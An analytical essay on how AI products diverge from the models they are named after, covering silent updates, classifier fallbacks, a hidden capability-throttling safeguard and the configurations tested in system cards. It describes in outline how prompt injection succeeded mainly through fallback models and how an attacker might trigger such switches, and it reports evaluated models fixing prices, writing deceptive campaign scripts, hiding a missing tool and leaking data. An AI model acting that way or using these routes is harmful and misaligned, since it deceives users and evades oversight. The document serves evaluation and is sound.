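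Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology, knowing it would stop many harmless questions. Over several weeks, the company rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate permitted from restricted content, and asked internal and external experts for comments. It then used the revised rules to produce new training data and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 can now help people interpret laboratory results or understand symptoms. It still hands over requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists remain largely unable to use it for their work.

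Anthropic trained a neural network for this update, the classifier, but the ID "claude-fable-5" covers only the main model's weights. The update could affect a person asking about a blood test as much as a new model would, because a different model now wrote the answer. The fallback for blocked requests had also changed, from Opus 4.8 in June to Opus 5 for biology by August. A person who asked "Fable 5" the same question in both months could have received answers from two different models, possibly neither of them Fable.

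Anthropic's infrastructure page describes minor differences in behavior, but this update made more than a minor difference. It also concerns one of the gravest risks the company assesses. Anthropic says that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, so it matters a great deal which requests the classifier blocks. The company checked that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement does not report how many harmful requests get through. The update may have removed only needless blocks, but a July test of Fable 5's biology safeguards describes a classifier that Anthropic no longer used in September, and readers cannot tell this from the model's name alone.

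### The same name with a changed model

In ChatGPT, the same name can refer to different weights. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares two versions of the default model, GPT-5 Instant, from 15 August and 3 October 2025. OpenAI updated the model to help it recognize distress and guide people toward support. By OpenAI's own measure, the update reduced responses that fell short of the desired behavior by 65% to 80%. Users saw the name GPT-5 both before and after the update. OpenAI published the addendum on 27 October, so for 24 days people were using the new version while the original system card described an earlier one.

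OpenAI has since made such updates regularly and now labels them by month in its safety documents. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) includes scores for three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant. The table shows some of these scores, along with those for the models that came before and after. The figures for long conversations are the share of the model's messages that broke no safety policy, and the figures for the other tests are the share of responses that did not contain prohibited content.

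| Test | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant, launch | GPT-5.5 Instant, May | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, long conversations | 81.6% | 83.9% | 85.2% | 96.7% | 90.1% |
| Self-harm, standard test | 84.6% | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 87.2% | 82.9% | 99.1% | 93.9% | 92.2% |
| Gore | 81.2% | 60.4% | 79.7% | 82.7% | 76.5% |

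The number in a model's name is a poor guide to these safety scores, though it may be a fair guide to ability. On the first test, the score rose by 2.3 points from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.5, then by another 12.8 points over two updates that kept the name GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI calls the later 6.6-point drop from the June version to GPT-5.6 Sol statistically significant, so a rise almost twice as large on the same test is unlikely to be chance. OpenAI also reports that the drop did not show up in trials with real users.

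OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards that ChatGPT adds to the model, so new classifiers cannot explain the differences. It deliberately chose difficult cases, and the failure rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

Monthly updates also make documents harder to compare. When OpenAI reports a score for an older model, it uses the latest version of that model and warns that the figure may differ from the one it published at launch. Two system cards can therefore give different scores for "GPT-5.5 Instant" and both be correct.

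GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna each had two versions in use at once under the same name. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI introduced new versions of both in ChatGPT, but ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, kept the July versions. OpenAI distinguishes the versions in its system card by adding the month in brackets.

The same thing probably happened with GPT-6. In late September 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* presented two cheaper relatives of the company's flagship, GPT-6 Astra. Subscribers could use them in ChatGPT Work and Codex, according to Gangwar's *ChatGPT's new GPT-6 Sol and Luna models are faster* (2026). About two weeks later, on 7 October, OpenAI published a further safety document, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), subtitled "October 2026 update".

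The October document has its own chapter on data and training, and new rounds of tests on prohibited content, users under 18, jailbreaks, health, mental health, factual errors and deception. A company would be unlikely to repeat all this for a changed setting, so the update most likely involved new weights. The earlier release had gone to Work and Codex, while many of the October tests concern everyday conversation. Most plausibly, OpenAI adapted the two models for ordinary ChatGPT, as it had in August. In that case, "GPT-6 Sol" also referred to two models at once, distinguished only by month.

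OpenAI has also released GPT-6.1 Sol, so it marks some changes to Sol with a decimal and others with a month. The decimal is part of the name people see and quote, but the month is easy to lose, and without it no one can match a complaint or test result to a version.

### Public logs of changes

Logs can supply some of the information that version names leave out. Anthropic publishes a dated log of the core system prompts for its website and mobile apps. In August 2026 the log went back to July 2024 and contained prompts for 17 models. It lists three for Claude Sonnet 4.5, dated 29 September 2025, 19 November 2025 and 18 January 2026. Someone investigating a strange answer from December 2025 can look up the instructions that applied at the time and test them with the same model snapshot through the API.

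In August, Anthropic's log of changes outside the weights had only one entry for each model from the 4.6 generation onward. Anthropic attributed this to each model ID being a single fixed snapshot. But a fixed snapshot can have more than one prompt, because a company can rewrite a prompt without changing the weights. By November, the documentation listed three prompts for Opus 5.

The log does not cover the API or Claude Code, so it would not have shown the April 2026 instruction that shortened Claude Code's answers. It also omits the text added for tools and features, users' memories, the classifiers and the default effort levels. Anthropic announced the August classifier update in one separate post and explained the Claude Code problems in another. Anyone reconstructing the system as it was on a given day has to combine several sources, and some changes may not be in any of them.

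OpenAI's release notes announce new features and model updates by date, and its system cards rely on them to define version labels. For example, the "June Update" of GPT-5.5 Instant links to the entry for 24 June 2026 in the ChatGPT release notes. But the notes mostly describe changes without reproducing them, so an outsider cannot use them to rerun an old configuration, as they can with one of Anthropic's prompts. The entries are also spread over more than one page. In the GPT-5 addendum, the August version links to the ChatGPT release notes, and the October version links to a separate set of notes about models.

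The three serving faults of August 2025 would not have appeared in either company's log as they happened, because the changes were unintended. An outsider can detect such a problem only by measuring the answers.

### Measuring drift from outside

The best-known attempt to measure changes between versions is *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many users who already suspected that GPT-4 was getting worse took the paper as proof.

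Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied within days, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), that the paper confused capability, which is what a model can do under suitable conditions, with behavior, which is what it does with a particular prompt. The first test used only prime numbers. When Narayanan and Kapoor added numbers that were not prime, the March version called nearly every number prime and the June version called almost none prime, so the accuracy figures had measured a change in the model's usual guess. The June version had also begun to put formatting marks around its code, which the programming test counted as failure without checking whether the code was correct.

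Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added non-prime numbers to the test. The March version then scored 84%, and the June version scored 51%, about what guessing would achieve. A gap remained, so the choice of numbers did not fully explain the first result. Chen and colleagues attributed part of the gap to the June version being less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step, again a change in behavior that could leave the underlying ability intact. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that such changes can hurt users as much as a loss of ability. For example, a program that passes GPT-4's output straight to a computer stops working when the formatting changes, however capable the model is.

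The comparison was possible because OpenAI offered the two versions as separate dated snapshots. The study therefore compared two names, while the drift affected people who used ChatGPT or a moving alias. *ChatLog* (2023) addresses the other case. It put questions from 21 language benchmarks to ChatGPT, some every month and some every day, and saved the answers. Such a record can reveal changes that the company never announces and date them to within a day, but it can't identify their cause, a question the paper deliberately leaves aside.

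## What is being assessed when a router or fallback picks the model?

A test of a product with a router or fallback measures two or more models at once, in proportions that depend on the test questions. In a test of coding agents that Anthropic reported in September 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that testers sent to Claude Fable 5.1. Every successful attack in that test succeeded against Opus, so treating the result as a score for Fable's weights would attribute Opus's failures to Fable.

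### Two ways of switching models

A router picks a model before any model has answered. ChatGPT's router for GPT-5 at first chose mainly by the difficulty of the request, but in September 2025 OpenAI announced that it would also route by topic. It would send conversations that showed signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen, because it expected a reasoning model to handle them better.

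A fallback happens after a classifier's block and usually switches to a weaker model that could do less damage. According to the newsletter Natural20, Anthropic says this happens in less than 5% of Fable sessions on average. What happens after a block depends on how the person accesses the model.

| Access to Fable | After a block | What the user or developer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Apps, default setting | A substitute answers | A notice that names the substitute |
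| Apps, switching turned off | The conversation pauses | A choice to edit the message or send it to another model |
| API, default setting | The API returns a refusal | A stop reason and usually a category, such as "cyber" |
| API, server-side fallback turned on | A substitute answers within the same call | The name of the model that answered and a marker at the handoff |

With server-side fallback, developers can list up to three substitute models or accept the one Anthropic recommends for each category of request. Anthropic does not publish these recommendations for each model, so developers find out which substitute was used by reading the responses.

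According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 have fallbacks of their own, and in the apps the substitute keeps answering for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. One flagged message can therefore determine which model answers dozens of later, harmless ones. Two models can also write parts of the same answer, because if the classifier fires while the API is streaming a response, the substitute continues from the text already sent.

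The model that answers Fable 5's blocked requests can also change, as it did for biology when Opus 5 replaced Opus 4.8. Anthropic's system card had defined this fallback in June as "the most recent Claude Opus model", but Anthropic kept Opus 4.8 for hacking requests. In a test of writing exploits for the Firefox browser, Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8% of attempts and Opus 5 in 52.4%. If Anthropic had followed the June definition for hacking too, blocked requests would have gone to Opus 5, which is much more capable at hacking but has its own classifiers.

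The substitute may also differ between the apps and the API. *Fallbacks*, a guide to the testing tool of the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists Opus 4.8 as the only substitute the API permits for Fable 5. If the list is up to date, Opus 5 answers a blocked biology question in the app, but Opus 4.8 answers it through the API.

### The hidden safeguard of June 2026

When Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026, it had a classifier that flagged requests about frontier AI development, such as building the software that trains large models or designing AI chips. Fable still answered flagged requests, but Anthropic made the model less effective on them. According to the system card, as reported by Fortune (2026), this would be "not visible to the user", whereas users were notified when requests about hacking or biology were blocked. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about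 0.03% of traffic.

Anthropic said it was concerned that Fable could speed up other developers, who might build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, and it argued that a technical barrier would also stop those most willing to break the terms. Keeping the switch secret has a practical advantage, because people who can see it can learn which wordings set off the classifier and avoid triggering it.

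Critics objected to both the restriction and the secrecy. Jeremy Howard, cofounder of the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, proposed the opposite rule: the lab with the best model should not use it for frontier AI work, but everyone else should have access to it. Others argued that users should either get what they ask for or be told that they won't.

The secrecy was the bigger problem for evaluators, because a poor result on a machine-learning task could have come from a lack of ability or from the safeguard, and testers got no notice when the safeguard was active. The safeguard could also have affected evaluations far more often than the estimated 0.03%, since a benchmark of AI research tasks could consist almost entirely of requests that the classifier was built to detect.

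On 10 June, Anthropic announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason for the block, according to Fortune (2026). *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's statement to Wired: "We made the wrong tradeoff." Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to stop blocking such requests altogether.

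Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June. The new version describes the safeguard as a fallback like the others and omits a footnote about a model's alignment (how closely its behavior matched Anthropic's intentions) under the original safeguard. A section on the model's welfare still mentions the old method as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities" and reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures. The card's changelog lists the edits but does not reproduce the old wording.

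The episode also showed that a company can change a model's behavior on selected topics without retraining it or telling anyone. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* points out that the same approach could make an honest model less honest on sensitive questions, or make an impartial one favor a particular company or government. This is a possibility, not a finding about any product. Tests of the trained model alone cannot rule it out, and tests of the product can detect it only if they include requests that trigger the change.

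### Why two scores and a routing share are not enough

Even when every switch is visible, the two models' scores and their shares of traffic do not determine how safe the product is. Suppose a product receives 1,000 requests, of which 40 are risky and the rest cannot lead to harm. Model A answers 20% of risky requests harmfully, and model B answers 5% harmfully, so A alone would give 8 harmful answers and B alone would give 2. If the product sends 5% of its traffic, or 50 requests, to B, it would give 2 harmful answers if those 50 included every risky request and 8 if they included none.

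If a classifier chooses those 50 and catches 36 of the 40 risky requests, B handles 36 of them and A handles 4. The expected number of harmful answers is

*36 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.20 = 2.6*

If the product chooses the 50 at random, B receives only 2 risky requests on average, and the expected number is

*2 × 0.05 + 38 × 0.20 = 7.7*

The models and the share are the same in both cases, but random routing leads to three times as many harmful answers.

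The general formula shows what is missing. Let *r* be the probability that a given request goes to B, and let *a* and *b* be the probabilities that A and B would answer it harmfully. Write *s* for the average of *r*, which is B's share of the traffic, and *ā* and *b̄* for the averages of *a* and *b* over all requests. Then

*harm per request = (1 − s)ā + s b̄ − Cov(r, a − b)*

The part before the covariance, *Cov*, is the weighted average, which a reader could calculate from the two models' scores and the routing share. The covariance measures whether B tends to receive the requests on which it is safer than A. In the example, the weighted average is 7.7 harmful answers per 1,000 requests. Random routing has a covariance of zero, so it leaves that rate unchanged, while the classifier's choices lower it by 5.1. If B tends to receive requests on which it is *less* safe than A, the covariance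 is negative and the product gives more harmful answers than the weighted average.

Knowing how many risky requests the classifier catches is also not enough to predict the number of harmful answers, because the requests it misses may be unusual. Suppose the four missed requests are so well disguised that A answers all of them harmfully. The expected total is then 5.8 harmful answers instead of 2.6, even though A's average rate of harmful answers over all 40 risky requests may still be 20%.

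A similar gap appears in the Fable 5 results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. Fable 5 fell back to Opus in 20.9% of its trials, so a weighted average of their scores would be 86.9%, but Fable 5 scored 84.3%. With 445 trials, chance could explain the difference. The flagged tasks may also have been unusually hard for Opus, or the work may have suffered when Opus took over partway through.

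### Cyber tests of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The gap between the two products is widest in hacking. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 wrote a working Firefox exploit in 88.4% of 250 attempts, ten times the rate of Opus 4.8. In the Chrome exploit test, which has 16 steps toward full control, Mythos 5 averaged 10.75 steps and Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56.

Anthropic published no such scores for Fable 5. Because the classifiers fired consistently across all of Anthropic's cyber tests, the company concluded that Fable performs almost the same as Opus 4.8 on these tasks and gives attackers no more help than Opus does. This conclusion is reasonable for requests that the classifiers catch. But an attacker who gets past them reaches a model with the same weights as Mythos, so the assessment also depends on how hard the classifiers are to evade.

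The evidence on that point is fairly good but not conclusive. Anthropic built an automated attacker that could rewind a conversation after a block and split a task into smaller pieces. It completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8. Within a few hours, the UK institute's testers found a way to get answers to single hacking questions. After about two more days, they could sometimes get Fable to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably complete a long attack before launch.

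The 5% presumably covers only work Fable itself did. If the system hands an attacker over to Opus 4.8, the attacker can continue with that model, which was much easier to misuse in the same test. The fallback is meant to prevent Fable from adding to the help attackers can already get, and it does not reduce the help available from Opus.

### Attacks that succeed through the substitute

A fallback can also make a product less safe. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 against these attacks with its fallbacks switched on. The table shows the results without the additional checks specific to prompt injection.

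| Test of Fable 5.1 | Share answered by a substitute | Attacks that succeeded overall | Success rate through a substitute | Success rate against Fable itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | 23% | 0.1% | 0.06% | 0.07% |
| Coding, earlier attacker | 95% | 9.26% | 9.77% | 0 of 369 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | about 64% | 56.87% | about 89% | 0 of 2,826 |
| Web browsing | 16% | 2.64% | about 12% | about 0.9% |

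The rates of 89%, 12% and 0.9% are calculated from Anthropic's totals. Gray Swan, a security company, built the benchmark from attacks that had worked in its public competitions. The fallback made no visible difference on that benchmark. In the coding tests, by contrast, an automated attacker that had trained on the test scenarios succeeded only through the substitute model.

These results distort comparisons between models. The earlier attacker succeeded at most 0.3% of the time against the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5, which made it look far safer than Fable 5.1. But Sonnet 5 never used a fallback in that test, so the comparison was mostly between Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1's fallback, Opus 4.8. For a customer choosing a coding agent, the overall rate is still the right one to compare, because the customer gets the fallback too.

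The zeros in the last column don't show that Fable would resist all of the attacks. Fable answered only the requests that the classifiers let through, and those may have contained the weaker or less obvious attacks. To find out whether Fable would have resisted the rest, a tester would have to run it on the same attacks without the fallback.

Anthropic designed the cyber classifier to stop people from using Fable for hacking, but in these tests it switched agents to a model that attackers could hijack more easily. Because the classifiers also check files and web pages, an attacker could in principle plant text about hacking to trigger the switch. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. With its extra checks for prompt injection turned on, the stronger attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 fell to 12.8%, the lowest of the Claude models in that test.

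### Auditing the product with fallbacks on

Anthropic's main test of alignment is an automated audit, in which one AI model tries to provoke bad behavior in another and a third judges the conversations. Most of these audits test the model without the product's safeguards. At launch, Anthropic inferred from an audit of this kind that Fable 5 would be about as well aligned as Mythos 5.

The company also ran a smaller audit of Fable 5 with its safeguards on, using about 440 attempts to elicit misuse. Requests fell back to Opus in over half of conversations, compared with a reported average of under 5% of ordinary sessions. Fable appeared less susceptible to misuse than Opus 4.8 with its own classifiers.

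The September system card reports the effect of fallbacks in about 720 simulated conversations per model. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 with all its classifiers and fallbacks. It ran Mythos 5.1 with every classifier except the cyber ones, and when a classifier blocked Mythos, no other model took over. Fable came out slightly less aligned overall because its fallback models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused.

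The June and September results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. In June, Anthropic compared Fable with the model it falls back to, and in September it compared Fable with a version of Fable that could not fall back. The September result shows that the inference drawn at launch was slightly too favorable. A classifier can correctly identify a dangerous request and still make the outcome worse if the original model would have refused and the substitute does not.

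The audit score may exaggerate the practical harm. Anthropic notes that the substitute models are less capable, and that at such low scores the audit mostly measures whether a model is willing to give slight help, not how much damage that help could do. For a request about weapons, a poor answer from a willing but weak model may be safer than a strong model's rare failure to refuse. Someone judging the product would need to measure both the willingness and the capability of the model that actually answers.

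### How evaluators record a fallback

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing tool, lets evaluators decide what happens when a classifier blocks a request. By default, it treats the refusal as an ordinary answer, which typically scores zero and looks the same as a genuine failure. Evaluators can instead have a fallback model answer the request, or have Inspect record the attempt as an error.

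A table could list very different Terminal-Bench scores under the name "Fable 5", depending on how it counts trials that a classifier interrupts. If Fable 5, like Mythos 5, succeeds in 88% of uninterrupted trials, and interrupted trials fail when no substitute takes over, then counting refusals as failures would give a score of about 70%. Allowing the fallback gives the reported 84.3%, and leaving out the interrupted trials would give 88%.

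The 70% figure is relevant to a developer who uses the API without a fallback, and the 84.3% figure to someone whose product switches to one automatically. The 88% figure comes closest to measuring the weights, but only on tasks that the classifiers allow.

When a substitute model answers, Inspect records which model the evaluator requested, which one answered and how many requests fell back, so readers can separate the results by model, as Anthropic did for prompt injection. But the fallback option works only on Anthropic's own API. UK AISI warns that Inspect ignores it on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The same test script can therefore measure a mixture of models on Anthropic's API and count refusals on those services.

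After a conversation falls back, Anthropic's API sends later requests in that conversation straight to the substitute for about an hour. The API identifies a conversation by a code calculated from its opening text, so an evaluator who reruns an identical test within the hour may reach the substitute without the request going to Fable first. Inspect records these cases too, but anyone who treats the runs as independent tests of Fable will underestimate how much its results vary.

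Outside evaluators also have less freedom than Anthropic to turn the safeguards off. As its models have become more capable, Anthropic has begun to require that external evaluations run with the blocking classifiers on. The results are closer to what customers experience, and evaluators can use the logs to tell which model gave each answer. But they cannot find out how Fable would have responded to the requests it was prevented from answering.

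## What do system cards test, the model or the product?

System cards mostly report tests of the model. For its June 2026 card on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic ran most tests on Mythos 5 without the public product's safeguards. Most of the safety scores in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also come from a model with the product's safeguards switched off. Both cards also include some tests of finished products, and the configuration can change from one page to the next, so readers have to check it for every score.

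### From model cards to system cards

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) as a one- or two-page record for each trained model, giving its intended uses and its accuracy for different groups of people. One of their examples was a model that detects smiles in photographs. A model like that does one job, so testing it comes close to testing any product that uses it.

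In 2022, Meta's first system card explained step by step how Instagram decides which posts appear first in a user's feed. Many models make that decision together, and a separate card for each would not have told users why they saw a particular post. The card was a guide to a product and, unlike today's system cards, contained no safety scores.

OpenAI's GPT-4 system card of March 2023 covered both the model and the product. It discussed tests of dangerous abilities and measures outside the model, such as usage policies and monitoring for abuse. But its main comparison was between two sets of weights, an early version of GPT-4 and the launch version, which had more safety training.

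Other developers adopted the name "system card" for long documents about one new model. Anthropic now describes its own system cards as discussing a particular new model, while its separate Risk Reports assess the overall risk from all its models together with its safeguards. The Risk Report is therefore the Anthropic document that comes closest to assessing whole systems.

### What each chapter of the Anthropic card tests

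Anthropic calls Mythos 5 and Fable 5 two configurations of one model, and decided case by case which to test. For some tests it used a "helpful-only" version, which has had little or no training to refuse harmful requests.

| Chapter or test | Configuration tested |
|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons: expert probing, trials with human teams, automated tests on known weapons | An earlier helpful-only version, usually with web search and research tools for the human participants |
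| Chemical and biological weapons: automated tests on novel weapons, exercise in plant biology | Final Mythos 5 |
| Hacking ability | Mythos 5 through the API, safeguards off |
| Strength of the hacking safeguards | Fable 5, or Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards |
| Harmful requests, child safety, self-harm, elections | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 through the API without a system prompt, and Fable 5 on claude.ai |
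| Political even-handedness | Fable 5 with the public claude.ai prompt |
| Social bias | Mythos 5 without a system prompt |
| Agents: misuse and prompt injection | Mythos 5, except for a helpful-only version in simulated influence campaigns |
| Alignment | Mythos 5 and earlier snapshots, plus a smaller audit of Fable 5 with safeguards |
| Model welfare | Mainly Mythos 5 |
| Capabilities | Mythos 5, Fable 5 or both, depending on the benchmark |

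Testers use a helpful-only version mainly because refusals can hide ability. A model that declines to explain how to make a toxin gets the same score as one that doesn't know. However, no customer uses the helpful-only weights. Anthropic did not directly compare that version with the final Mythos 5, though it expects their dangerous abilities to be broadly similar. Even the helpful-only version sometimes considered refusing or holding back on weapons tasks.

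The plant biology exercise used the final model, but its result differs greatly from what a Fable user would have seen. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a defense against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all three teams that had one, which suggests that access to Mythos 5 offset the specialists' advantage. The launch version of Fable 5 blocked almost all biology requests and would presumably have passed much of this work to Opus 4.8.

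Software around the model can also affect a test meant to measure the model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards at length, quotes an example from Anthropic's November 2026 card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Teams in a biology exercise ran into operational problems that Anthropic attributed to "specific product surfaces and tool use" and not necessarily to the model's ability, so the exercise may have understated what the same weights could do with better software.

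### Testing one model's safeguards on another

Much of the evidence on Fable 5's hacking safeguards comes from attacks on a different model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic and Gray Swan held a public contest inviting people to attack Opus 4.8 fitted with similar defenses. A "probe" used the model's internal activity to flag suspicious traffic, and a classifier then helped decide whether to block it. The classifier was the same as Fable's, but the probe had to be trained separately for Opus.

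By 5 June, participants had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equates to roughly 1,000 hours of work. Nobody found a universal jailbreak (an attack that unlocks most or all hacking tasks), and only two attacks worked on individual tasks. A private contest on Fable itself drew 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded. Participants in these contests could not use the API or rewind a conversation after a block, so they couldn't run the kind of automated attack a determined criminal might build.

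The public contest is good evidence about the general design of the defenses but weaker evidence about Fable, because a probe trained on one model's internal activity may miss things in another's. The version of the safeguards also mattered. Trajectory Labs, one of the outside testers, had developed an attack against an earlier version and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. It then got Opus 4.8 to exploit a vulnerability in Firefox.

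### "The model itself" in the agent tests

In the chapter on agents, Anthropic reports results only for Mythos 5. It argues that running these tests on Fable would mix the safeguards' interventions with the model's own responses. This is a sound reason if the purpose is to improve training, because when a classifier blocks a request, nobody learns what the model would have done.

But a model can't act as an agent without instructions and tools, so the tests had to include some. To measure malicious use of its coding tool, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 the standard Claude Code tools and system prompt and ran 122 requests ten times each. The model refused 90.25% of the malicious requests and helped with 99.64% of the others. The test removes the classifiers and the fallback from *B = f(W, P, C, T, R, S, H)* but keeps one particular prompt (*P*) and set of tools (*T*). A developer who gives the same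 weights a different prompt and tools may get different results.

The prompt injection tests do include safeguards designed to stop such attacks. The table shows how often attacks succeeded when the model browsed the web with reasoning switched on.

| Model | No added safeguards | Safeguards deployed in June | Updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 6.5% | 0% |
| Mythos Preview | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0% |
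| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 0.08% |

Only the middle column describes the protection products had at the time. Anthropic was still planning to deploy the updated safeguards. Mythos 5 did slightly better than Opus 4.8 without safeguards but much worse with the deployed ones.

Anthropic called Fable 5 "our most robust generally-available model" against prompt injection because it shares its weights with Mythos 5. The claim fits the coding and computer-use tests, in which Mythos 5 beat Opus 4.8 both with and without safeguards, but not the web browsing tests. Anthropic also described Fable's classifiers and fallback as protection on top of the model's own behavior, but in its September tests of Fable 5.1, attacks on a coding agent succeeded only through the fallback model.

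The alignment chapter takes the same approach. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 with a variety of prompts and harnesses, and says it did not focus on differences caused by changes to the Claude app or Claude Code. The main audit included about 2,900 investigations per model, compared with about 440 in the audit of Fable with its safeguards on.

In an outside test, Andon Labs had Fable 5 manage a simulated vending machine business. Fable was the only one of three competing models to start fixing prices with its rivals. Anthropic confirms in a footnote that no request in this test fell back to Opus 4.8, so readers can attribute the behavior to Fable's weights. Few other results come with such a clear statement of which model answered.

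### Two names in one table of scores

The capabilities chapter switches between the two names most often. Of the 26 rows of scores in its summary table, 15 have a score for Mythos 5 only, seven for Fable 5 only and four for both. On a legal benchmark, Anthropic reports Mythos's score for the public tasks and Fable's for a private set.

Where Mythos 5 and Fable both have scores, the difference is usually small. On SWE-bench Pro, for example, Mythos scored 80.3% and Fable 80%. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, Mythos scored 62.7 and Opus 4.8 scored 59.3, but Fable has no score. Since Fable's launch classifier blocked so many biology questions, Opus probably answered some Fable users' medical questions. The overall quality of the answers they got may have been closer to Opus's level.

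Even Anthropic mixed up the names. Two days after publishing the card, it corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on the figures for three benchmarks.

Anthropic tests both configurations in the chapter on harmful requests, and warns there that its Fable results are a snapshot from early June 2026. System prompts and classifiers differ between surfaces and change on a different schedule from models. The tests used a near-final version of the claude.ai prompt, so the results may not have matched the product exactly even on launch day.

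Two tests in that chapter also show that the choice of configuration depends on the question. For political even-handedness, Anthropic used 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing viewpoints and applied the public system prompt, which instructs Claude to treat viewpoints fairly. Fable 5 presented opposing perspectives 70% of the time. For social bias, Anthropic used no system prompt and left Fable out because Fable's extra safeguards were not relevant to the questions. A developer with a different prompt can therefore rely on the political result less than on the bias result, which describes the weights alone.

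### Faults corrected in the prompt

Several of the faults that Anthropic found in Mythos 5 became less common on claude.ai because the company changed the system prompt, not the weights. Self-harm conversations are the best-measured case, but there are others:

- **Illegal drugs.** The model gave specific advice on use when it judged that the user would go ahead anyway. The new prompt tells it to withhold doses, timing and combinations, but still to give information that could save a life in the moment.
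- **Eating disorders.** After users described restrictive eating, the model more often brought up numbers such as their body mass index or calorie counts. It usually did so to persuade them that they had a problem.
- **Elections.** The model wrote campaign scripts that were meant to look as if they came from local residents, although its reasoning acknowledged that this could be deceptive.
- **Child safety.** Asked for the warning signs of grooming, the model included examples of the language that groomers use. Summaries of its reasoning also sometimes showed sensitive material that the final answer left out.

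Developers who use the API use the model without these instructions. Anthropic encourages them to add comparable safeguards in several of these areas, and they can copy from the core prompt it publishes. But they first have to know about the problem, and the advice is scattered through a document of more than 300 pages.

Fixes made in a product's prompt are easy to miss. For example, the claude.ai prompt directs people with eating disorders to the National Alliance for Eating Disorders. Without that instruction, the model may still name an older helpline that has closed. Someone building a diet app on the model could test it on hundreds of ordinary questions and never notice the problem.

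The child safety results have another limitation. Fable 5 scored higher on claude.ai than through the API, but claude.ai is only for adults. Businesses that serve children have to build their own products on Claude and add their own safeguards.

### OpenAI's tests of models and products

OpenAI makes a similar choice for a similar reason. In the GPT-6 Astra card, published on 3 September 2026, OpenAI explains that it tests safety without system-level safeguards to make sure the model's underlying behavior is good enough. It gave the same explanation for GPT-5.6.

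For its tests of deception, OpenAI also left out the standard instructions that all its own products include to prevent deception. In one of these tests, the model needed a search tool that wasn't available. The older GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as likely as Astra to fail to admit this. That is good evidence that training improved the model, but the test doesn't measure how often ChatGPT users will encounter the problem.

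Other tests in the card include parts of the product. OpenAI tested answers to users under 18 with its protections for teenagers in place. It ran difficult conversations about self-harm and violence with and without a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. In another test, it simulated more than 50,000 coding tasks from its own staff, and Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehavior than Sol. These tasks were realistic, but OpenAI's engineers may use the tool differently from customers.

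Gray Swan, an outside tester, measured prompt injection against a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" of Astra. The estimated chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI does not specify which safeguards Astra had or whether Sol had them too, so the improvement could come from the weights, the safeguards or both.

The clearest comparison of a model with a product concerns agents in a simulated workplace. OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions on when to ask the user for approval, such as before buying something. The table shows how often an agent caused harm the user had not intended, such as leaking data or making an unauthorized payment.

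| Configuration | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the policy | 19.7% | 13.5% | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| With the policy, the default for users | 7.2% | 5.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Astra's rate is 15.4 points lower than Sol's without the policy and 5 points lower with it. Astra is safer either way, but a customer who saw only the first row would overestimate the benefit of switching. The policy also didn't reduce Astra's data leaks, which occurred in 4.3% of cases without it and 4.5% with it.

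### A product with its own tests

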